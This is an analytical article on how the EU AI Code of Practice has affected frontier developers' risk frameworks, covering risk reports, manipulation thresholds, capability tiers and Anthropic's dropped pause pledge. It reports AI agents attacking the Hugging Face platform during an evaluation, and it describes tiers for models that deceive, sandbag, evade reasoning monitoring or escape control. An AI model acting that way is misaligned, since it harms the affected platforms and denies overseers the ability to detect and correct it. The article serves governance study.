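System cards existed before the Code. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists them among the things the company has done "for years". Anthropic also publishes one with each new model family, and Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. The Code's main addition is therefore what a report must contain, such as a detailed justification for accepting the risk and a plan for the model's next six months.

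The Code's influence is easiest to trace in OpenAI's rules for updating these reports. Every six months, the company will decide whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will skip the update in three cases:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which OpenAI cites here by appendix number.

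OpenAI will also update a report sooner if something materially undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident, further training that changes the model's capabilities, or new connections with OpenAI's other systems. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests to check whether the model needs more safeguards or the report needs revising.

Anthropic publishes a similar document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's AI systems could cause harm, what the company does to prevent it, and how high it judges the overall risk to be. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports, and independent outsiders can review them. The reports cover much of what a Model Report must contain and follow a comparable timetable. But Anthropic treats them as part of its voluntary policy, so it is hard to say whether the Code prompted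 them. The GovAI team member suggests that Google could publish something similar.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, in a study for the risk management organisation SaferAI, provide the most detailed measurement. In December 2025, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

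The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, company A scores 60 and 10 percent on two equally weighted criteria, and company B scores 0 and 50 percent. Their overall scores are 35 and 25 percent, but a company that combined their best practices would score 55 percent. In the study, this combined score was 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

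| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the highest attainable score, possibly because companies can borrow its methods from other industries. Practice was still poor, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a position resembling a chief risk officer.

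The top score is lower in the area that includes deciding how much risk is acceptable than in any other. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. An explicit figure would also make it clear if the company later relaxed its standards.

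They also found that most companies had almost no process for discovering risks they hadn't already thought of, and that their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The Code's changelogs should reveal such changes, at least to the AI Office.

These percentages don't measure compliance with the Code. The benchmark is stricter than the Code in some respects, particularly in requiring explicit limits on probability and severity. It also reflects the researchers' views. They include Campos and Papadatos, who both favour tighter risk management for AI, and Campos led the work on the proposal behind the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that companies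 may not do what they write. Their study is most useful as a baseline, because it came out five months before OpenAI's new framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and several companion tables compare the Code's measures with the policies of eight companies. The institute found no public framework from three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other five were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

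The Code requires measurable tiers, but the Future of Life Institute found that most thresholds were descriptions in words and that companies rarely explained how they had chosen them. Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons risks.

xAI was the exception, with numerical limits. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI didn't connect these figures with any scenario of harm or with particular safeguards. A developer can therefore have a measurable threshold that reveals little about the danger or about what it would do on reaching it.

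The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found fuller frameworks at the same five companies as the American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Meta is one of the five but refused to sign the Code, so the Code can't be the only reason the frameworks became fuller.

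### What only the AI Office can read

These comparisons all rest on public documents, but the most detailed documents go to the AI Office. OpenAI describes its framework as a summary, which implies that the full version contains more. The full versions may include all the missing forecasts, margins and probability estimates, but they may also state them vaguely or leave some out. The public would see the same summary in each case.

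This makes the Code's effect on documentation hard for outsiders to measure. Stelling and colleagues concluded that published frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a means of holding them to account. That may be too pessimistic for a regulator with access to the full text, but it still applies to everyone else.

Confidential exchanges may even concern models that Europeans can't use. In April 2026 the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about several models, including cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, Reuters). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic's commitment to the Code included a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". He confirmed the talks but didn't say which documents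 Anthropic had supplied.

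## Did the Code make developers track harmful manipulation?

Henry Papadatos argued in AI Frontiers that a compulsory list of risks would make companies examine more of them. Harmful manipulation is the clearest test of whether the EU has had this effect, because few leading developers had a threshold for it before the Code appeared. Most already had thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the presence of those risks in a policy today is weak evidence of the EU's influence.

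### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracks persuasion |
| 11 March 2025 | The third draft of the Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its tracked categories |
| 10 July 2025 | The final Code keeps manipulation as one of four compulsory risks |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
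| December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind keeps its threshold in version 3.1 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the risk without tiers |

Developers knew about the requirement four months before the final text, when the third draft came out (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The draft's four risks are listed in *EU AI Act*, a set of comments by Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four and objected that the other three, including manipulation, presented open developers with "an impossible challenge" at that stage. The drafters kept all four risks in the final text.

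OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the categories in which its Preparedness Framework requires tests of new models, a month after the third draft of the Code. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The prospect of a European requirement evidently wasn't enough to make OpenAI keep the category.

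### Google's threshold

Google's framework uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added one for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The threshold covers changes that happen over the course of interactions with the model and could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

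Google labels the manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but the threshold still carries requirements. A model that reached it would need safeguards and a safety case, a written argument that those safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google would have to review and approve the safety case before releasing the model to outside users. In the same version, Google also called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory but, unlike for manipulation, attached no criteria for accepting risk to them.

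Google DeepMind kept the definition in version 3.1, but raised the recommended protection against model theft from security level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It made the same change for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the increase doesn't indicate a new view of manipulation. Google argued against stricter protection for manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

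Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set such levels for biological and similar weapons and for misaligned models, but not for manipulation. Google therefore has only one manipulation threshold and no formal lower level at which extra safeguards begin, although "alert thresholds" in its tests are supposed to show when a model is getting close to that threshold.

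### What a test of manipulation would measure

In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, a Google DeepMind representative said the company tests for harmful manipulation with a new suite of evaluations that "includes human participant studies". But Google's framework contains no sample sizes, results or passing scores. It also doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs counts as "substantial", or in how many situations a model must produce that change before Google calls the effect systematic.

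Google would have to decide how large an effect crosses its threshold. Suppose 2,000 people consider a risky investment. Half of them talk to a model instructed to promote it, and the other half read a leaflet. If 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second choose the investment, the model's effect is 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 6 to 14 points for groups of this size. The model would be below a threshold of 15 points.

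Suppose a third group of 1,000 people talks to a skilled human salesperson, and 28 percent of them invest. The model's advantage over the salesperson is only two points, which is too small for this study to distinguish from chance. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and both comparisons fit it because leaflets and salespeople exist in that world. The developer can therefore choose either one, and that choice could decide whether the model appears dangerous.

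Even a model that is no more persuasive than a human salesperson could add a great deal of harm, because it can hold a million conversations at once. A study of individual conversations measures only the effect per person. To judge whether the harm could be severe in scale, the developer also has to estimate how many people a malicious user could reach, how long the effect lasts and whether other people would notice the campaign.

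Researchers also can't ethically try to swing a real election or talk patients out of their treatment, so they have to use small stakes or hypothetical choices. The Code nevertheless requires model tests to have "external validity", which means the results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. This is difficult for any dangerous capability, and especially for manipulation, which works by changing what people do with their own money, health or votes.

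The blank manipulation tier in METR's sample framework is a good indication of how immature the field was in August 2025. METR did suggest safeguards, such as:

- avoiding training or instructions that would make the model covertly influence users' opinions;
- publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation;
- working with social media platforms to limit uses that would favour one political group.

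METR listed two studies that developers might draw on, one about how persuasive language models are and the other about AI-written propaganda. But it gave no example of how manipulation might lead to catastrophe, although it gave several for cyberattacks and loss of control. Without such a scenario, a developer has no obvious place to set the threshold.

By 2026, the regulator and the signatories were working together on how to identify manipulation scenarios. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the Signatory Taskforce discussed this at its third meeting in March. Companies were still discussing it eight months after the final Code, which suggests that few of them had satisfactory scenarios.

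### OpenAI lists the risk without setting a level

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. That phrase and a later reference to undermining democratic processes are almost identical to the Code's wording. OpenAI's descriptions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks follow the Code even more closely. It's reasonable to conclude that OpenAI included manipulation in its framework because of the Code.

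However, the final chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also covers the distortion of beliefs, the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, and long exchanges in which people can't reasonably detect that they are being influenced. OpenAI's description mentions none of these, and its examples are all campaigns aimed at the public. The Code would clearly cover a model that talked a single central banker into a disastrous decision over several weeks, but OpenAI's examples don't suggest such a case.

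This narrower description suits OpenAI's preferred safeguard. The company argues that "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, may be the best way to address manipulation, rather than testing the model beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, because a persuasive article does little damage unless someone has the accounts, money and audience to spread it, and laboratory tests don't measure those things. A company that monitors its service may notice one customer producing thousands of near-identical political posts.

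Monitoring is much weaker against a long private conversation with one person, which may look like ordinary advice. It also detects misuse only after people have gained access to the model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't observe what users do with their own copies.

The Code treats monitoring and testing as complementary, and Commitment 3 requires signatories to do both for every risk they identify. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office took the same view at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, when it discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release. OpenAI's approach therefore includes only one of the two measures it committed to when it signed the Code.

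OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three compulsory risks, but acknowledges that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. The Code would accept a one-word estimate, but OpenAI doesn't publish one for manipulation.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fits manipulation poorly. It includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A manipulated election might do neither, and its effects would be spread over years and millions of people. OpenAI gives these figures only as examples, so the definition doesn't exclude manipulation, but the figures are little help to its staff in deciding when manipulation is severe enough to delay a release.

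### Does OpenAI's entry satisfy Measure 4.1?

Judging by the public text, OpenAI doesn't meet the Code's requirement to set risk tiers for harmful manipulation, because it publishes none. The Code lets developers use other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, which include manipulation. The drafters therefore accepted that tiers wouldn't work for every risk but still required them for manipulation.

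OpenAI's treatment of loss of control weakens the excuse that manipulation is too new a subject. OpenAI published three loss-of-control tiers, with examples, though it describes them as largely exploratory. It could have published something similar for manipulation, as Google did with its single exploratory level.

OpenAI's best defence is that its public document is a summary. OpenAI writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research", although no tier appears under the heading, and that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. These phrases suggest that the confidential version may contain a manipulation tier. If it does, OpenAI may be complying, and the AI Office can check. If it doesn't, OpenAI has fallen short of the Code, and its own rules require it to write and carry out a corrective plan.

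Google's threshold comes closer to what the Code requires: it is defined by capability, and Google requires safeguards for models that reach it. Whether it is measurable depends on the unpublished tests, because nobody could apply words like "substantially" consistently without a number or a detailed protocol.

### Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, like OpenAI, includes manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not in its voluntary list of dangers to track.

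California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't easily explain why the two companies track harmful manipulation. Their documents also serve that law, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list manipulation, whereas the Code makes the category compulsory. The EU is the most plausible reason these two companies include it at all, though Anthropic cites legal compliance in general and hasn't singled out the Code as the cause.

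xAI signed the safety chapter, so the requirement applies to it as well. The nearest thing to a manipulation threshold in its 2025 policy was the limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. MASK measures whether a model will say things it doesn't believe, and it isn't a good substitute for a test of manipulation. A model can be truthful and very persuasive, for example if it selects only the facts that favour one side. Another can lie constantly and convince nobody.

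Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, but had no category for persuasion. As a signatory, Microsoft must now cover manipulation in the framework it sends to the AI Office, regardless of what it publishes.

### Why did Google add its threshold?

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's post announcing the change, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the threshold "builds on and operationalizes" the company's work on how generative AI manipulates people. They also credited collaboration with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, but didn't mention the Code. The research explanation is believable, since a company needs some earlier work to write a manipulation threshold or design participant studies. But a company can study a risk for years without promising to act on it,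 so the research doesn't explain why Google made the promise that September.

The Code explains the timing somewhat better. Google had announced that it would sign, the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August, and Measure 4.1 required a manipulation tier. Google also used the Code's term, "harmful manipulation", and the same combination of beliefs, behaviour, high stakes and repeated interactions. Version 3.0 referred to "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, which Google replaced with "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1.

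The date of Google's September 2025 revision is weaker evidence of the Code's influence than it seems. Google published the first three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, seven to nine months apart, so a revision was due that autumn with or without the Code. The better evidence is the revision's content, though Google could have chosen words similar to the Code's because it was describing the same danger.

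Pressure from other developers is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI, probably Google's closest rival, had dropped persuasion five months earlier, and Anthropic's compliance framework came three months later. Google was adding a commitment that its main competitors lacked and that could only make its own releases harder.

Most likely, Google already had the research and the Code gave it a reason to turn that research into a threshold, though Google might have done so eventually anyway. The case for EU influence is stronger for OpenAI, which had removed the category from its policy and then listed the risk in a document written partly to comply with the Code.

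Other developers may have influenced how OpenAI worded its entry, if not its decision to write one. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because of the subject's "nascency", and warns that the tier "may be substantially changed over time". Eight months earlier, Google DeepMind had used similar language, calling the research "nascent" and its threshold exploratory. OpenAI seems to have borrowed this caveat from Google, but it did not publish a threshold of its own.

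## Has any developer moved the capability level at which it acts?

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a developer promising to act at a lower capability level than before. In April 2026 it added an earlier threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI carried its existing levels into its new framework almost word for word. Anthropic withdrew a promise about what it would do if its safeguards weren't good enough. xAI's published limits hardly describe capability.

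Four kinds of change in a policy are easy to confuse:

- **A lower line.** The same danger triggers safeguards sooner, for example if a developer acts when a model can solve four-hour hacking challenges instead of eight-hour ones.
- **A new line.** The developer sets a level for a danger that had none.
- **A reworded line.** The description changes, but roughly the same models would reach it.
- **A weaker consequence.** The level stays where it was, but the developer promises less once a model reaches it.

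Google also removed two lines outright.

| Developer and risk | Before the Code | Since the Code | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words | Reworded line |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | Tier 2 adds "small organizations", Tier 3 is the same as Critical | Reworded line |
| OpenAI, loss of control | Levels for AI self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | New line |
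| Google DeepMind, weapons | One level | The same level reworded, plus an earlier one | Lower line |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two levels, one with a tenfold cost reduction | One level without a figure | Reworded line, and one line removed |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Two levels, one with a doubling of speed as an example | Two levels without a figure | Reworded line |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | Two levels | One level, with regular risk assessments | One line removed, firmer consequence for the other |
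| Anthropic | Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Pledge dropped | Weaker consequence |
| xAI | Not established | Numerical limits on harmful answers and dishonesty | Not established |

### OpenAI's tiers beside its older levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised three months before the Code, has two levels for each danger it tracks. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" means it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written partly for the EU, uses three tiers instead.

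For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 is almost identical to High, the level for models that help novices, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 3 repeats Critical, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat, or use laboratory equipment to make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention.

By keeping its 2021 baseline, OpenAI prevented the threshold from rising as models improved. If each generation of models helped a novice 20 percent more than the last, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see only a 20 percent increase each time, even though the help would have doubled after four generations (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

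The cyber levels differ slightly. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Tier 2 uses the same phrases but also requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

This addition could narrow the threshold. A model that made a large state's hacking units much faster but was too complicated for a ten-person gang to use might count as High without reaching Tier 2. However, automating a whole attack replaces the specialists that small groups lack, so almost any real model would probably fall on the same side of both thresholds.

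The examples given for Tier 2 are more demanding than the tier's description. They include technical novelty, long stealthy campaigns and consistent attempts to avoid discovery. If OpenAI's staff treated these as requirements, a model would have to be more capable to reach Tier 2 than to reach High.

OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard to Tier 1, which covers models that offer little more than public sources, give experts minor help with weapons, or assist cyber operations that use known methods. In April 2025 OpenAI had deleted its old "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in how it applied the policy, and Tier 1 mostly restores a name for models below the first level with specific safeguards.

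The public framework has no tier for nuclear or radiological weapons, although the Code includes them in its first compulsory risk. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. It used nearly the same argument in 2025, when it moved these weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

### A lower definition of harm, but the same tiers

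OpenAI changed its definition of severe harm far more than its capability levels. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the new figures are about 40 times lower for casualties and 200 times lower for economic losses.

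If OpenAI had derived its tiers from the harm it wanted to prevent, it should have lowered them when it lowered the threshold for severe harm. A ransomware attack that cost $3 billion is severe under the newer definition but wasn't under the older one. A criminal group might manage such an attack with help from a Tier 1 model, since that tier includes material technical assistance with known methods. OpenAI left the main levels unchanged, which suggests that it copied them from the older policy without recalculating them.

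The two documents also differ in what happens when a model crosses a level. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI names safeguards for each level and, for the Critical level, promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The public version of the newer framework doesn't assign safeguards to particular tiers. Instead, OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless additional measures reduce that risk enough. The Code requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier, so the confidential version should contain one. The Preparedness Framework still applies, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise to halt. But the promise to halt doesn't appear in the public document written for regulators, which may make it harder for them to enforce.

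### Loss of control

OpenAI added thresholds for loss of control. In 2025 it tracked only one part of this danger, AI self-improvement. A model reached High if its effect, relative to 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached Critical if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that, for several months, progress that took about 20 weeks in 2024 took only four weeks.

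Other warning signs, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, sabotaging safeguards or copying itself to other computers, were "Research Categories". OpenAI studied them and described possible responses, but it set no capability thresholds for them. The newer framework brings some of these abilities into its tiers:

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to avoid control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below expert level | Deceives people only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
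| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Behaves so stealthily that monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping control |

Each tier combines two abilities that may not develop together. A model could be excellent at engineering but reveal all its plans in its written reasoning, or be mediocre at engineering but hide its intentions well. OpenAI doesn't explain which tier either model would be in. A strict reader would require both abilities, which would make the threshold much higher than if one were enough.

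OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. The exception is confusing because the table contains none of the measures of research speed in OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework. Readers still need that policy to find out when OpenAI would act on self-improvement.

Testing for Tier 2 is especially difficult because a model at that level can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. A reassuring result could mean either that the model is harmless or that it has fooled the testers. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a threshold as crossed in some cases where it can't rule out that a model has reached it. This is the best protection here, but OpenAI describes it as an example of how it applies safety margins and doesn't promise to do it in every case.

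### Which policy did OpenAI apply to Astra?

OpenAI first applied Critical, its highest cyber level, in 2026, to a model called Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

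OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework again when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company therefore made its most important threshold decision so far under its own policy, written before the final Code. Tier 3 of the newer framework has the same description as Critical, so the result should be the same under either document.

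OpenAI could have raised its threshold when Astra, a commercially valuable model, approached it, but it declared that Astra had crossed it. This is better evidence that a developer will keep to its capability level than any wording in a policy.

What happened next is harder to assess. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after Astra had come close to that threshold. A company that writes its rules for a dangerous capability level when it already has a model near that level loses part of the benefit of committing in advance.

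The older policy also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The release soon afterwards doesn't prove that OpenAI broke this rule, since the company says it significantly strengthened its protections first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists three areas of work: securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' reasoning, and alignment research. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin. A halt "until" safeguards are ready can therefore be short if the company quickly decides that they are ready.

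OpenAI has since made the consequences stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. The company had also:

- paused some internal training;
- held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra;
- introduced safety cases;
- decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

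OpenAI says these changes began in July, when its AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation. The changes affect what OpenAI does with powerful models more than the capability level at which it calls a model dangerous.

Because of Astra, OpenAI must also define a fourth cyber tier. The Code requires signatories to always have at least one tier that their models haven't reached, and OpenAI's public scale ends at Tier 3. The fourth tier must describe a model more dangerous than one that can already break into many well-protected systems by itself, perhaps a model that can defeat defenders who use equally capable AI.

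### Google's thresholds lost their numbers

Google DeepMind's capability thresholds became less measurable in the first version of its safety framework published after the Code, most clearly for cyberattacks. In February 2025, it had two cyber levels. A model reached the first if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. It reached the second if it significantly assisted high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024.

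In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the first level and reworded the second. A model now reaches the remaining level if it gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The new baseline alone would have lowered the threshold. In a hypothetical example, an attack costs $1 million without AI, $400,000 with the tools of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model. The model cuts the cost fivefold compared with 2024, which falls short of the old tenfold threshold. Compared with no AI, it cuts the cost by a factor of 12.5, which would have crossed that threshold. But Google deleted the tenfold figure at the same time, so an outsider can no longer tell whether such a model crosses the threshold.

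Removing the other cyber level looks more like a loosening. A model that let one criminal automatically attack hundreds of dentists and small shops would once have met that level's description. The policy no longer explicitly covers this case, so Google must first conclude that the combined harm is severe. It may, since many small attacks can add up.

Google made a similar change for automated AI research. The 2025 threshold covered models that "can" substantially accelerate AI progress or have already done so, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The newer wording covers only a model that Google or others have used to accelerate progress, and gives no example. Models will probably reach this threshold slightly later, since a company can have a capable model for months before it changes how its researchers work.

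For biological and similar weapons, the new wording is arguably broader. The earlier threshold covered help that substantially increased the ability of actors with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new one also includes actors with moderate resources. It replaces the fairly concrete "mass casualty event" with expected harm "at severe scale", for which Google gives no number.

These changes fit badly with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. Google removed numbers from its public framework in September 2025, which suggests that the Code has not made companies publish more precise thresholds. The version Google sends to the AI Office may contain figures that the public one lacks.

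The consequences of reaching a capability level became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. In February 2025, Google wrote that it might pause deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available, but it later removed this passage. In September, when it made that change, it also began requiring a safety case before any external deployment, rather than only before general release to the public. It also removed a warning that its adoption of the policy might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

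### The lower line of April 2026

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers the same actors as the older, "severe" level, and applies when helping them creates a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

Under this policy, Google previously treated a model that stayed below the severe level as an acceptable risk and needed no further justification. If such a model reaches the new level, Google must now assess how well the safeguards work and approve the remaining risk before release. The model doesn't need a safety case, and Google recommends no specific security level for it. Still, a less dangerous model than before can now need safeguards.

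Google doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe", so it's unclear how much lower the new level is. An attack that killed 30 people might be significant and one that killed 3,000 severe, but a developer could also put the boundary at 300. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower level but criticises this vagueness. Google created no such level for cyberattacks, so it hasn't replaced the one it removed in September.

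The second Tracked Capability Level concerns models that could undermine human control. Its status is new, but Google described the level in almost the same words in February 2025. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of control. In 2025 Google recommended automatically monitoring the model's reasoning in response. That September, it called the level illustrative and set no rule for accepting the risk.

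Under version 3.1, such a model must undergo regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google. If the internal risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards. The requirements at this level became stricter, but the level itself hardly moved.

At the same time, Google deleted a second, higher level for models whose intentions people couldn't detect even by monitoring their reasoning. Google's main safeguard would stop working for such models, and the company had written only that it was researching an answer. The severe thresholds that remain in this area all concern AI research, so a model that learned to hide its reasoning but didn't accelerate research would reach only the lower level. OpenAI, by contrast, included the ability to evade this kind of monitoring in its second loss-of-control tier.

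Version 3.1 also tightens the section on accepting risk. Under the September 2025 version, a model that had reached a threshold was acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions. In April 2026 Google removed "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements, though with generous exceptions. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate or decides that the benefits of publishing a model's parameters outweigh the risks. For misuse, the requirement to reduce the remaining risk applies only before external deployment, not before internal use.

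Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's policy doesn't mention the Code. Its opening list of related frameworks links to Anthropic's page on California's law, to OpenAI and to METR, but not to any EU document. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the policy's term "powerful capabilities" with the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", but this didn't change which models would trigger safeguards.

### Anthropic keeps thresholds but drops a pledge

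Anthropic loosened its policy after it signed the Code. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

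The two versions could treat the same model, with the same test results, differently. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model crosses one of its thresholds, and the safeguards will take four more months to finish. If the nearest competitor is a month behind, the old version would require a pause and the new one would not. A comparison of thresholds alone would miss this change.

By July 2026 Anthropic had also dropped radiological and nuclear threats from the policy's weapons thresholds, though its compliance framework still covers them.

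There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do. If one careful company stops while others continue, dangerous models still appear, and that company may lose its influence over how the industry develops. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, none would pause.

Other developers had already made some allowance for competitors, as Google does when it weighs the risk of a release against rival models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. This is more restrictive than a general exemption from pausing, at least on paper.

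### What does a signatory's loosening say about the Code?

The Code didn't prevent Anthropic, a signatory, from weakening a voluntary promise, but the change doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code. The pledge was in Anthropic's own policy, whereas the Code applies to the Safety and Security Framework that the company sends to the AI Office. Anthropic had argued two months earlier that legal requirements would stop companies from quietly abandoning good practices, but it had left this promise outside its compliance framework and abandoned it publicly.

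The Code still limits what Anthropic can do. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may not proceed with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and the measure makes no exception for a company with a close competitor. If Anthropic continued with inadequate safeguards because a rival was close behind, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was still acceptable.

But Anthropic also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It could argue that its model adds little danger when a rival is about to release a similar one. The AI Office might reject that argument. The Code's definition of "state-of-the-art" could support the Office, because eight of the twelve companies in METR's 2025 comparison had conditions for stopping development. The definition would no longer support it if most of them followed Anthropic.

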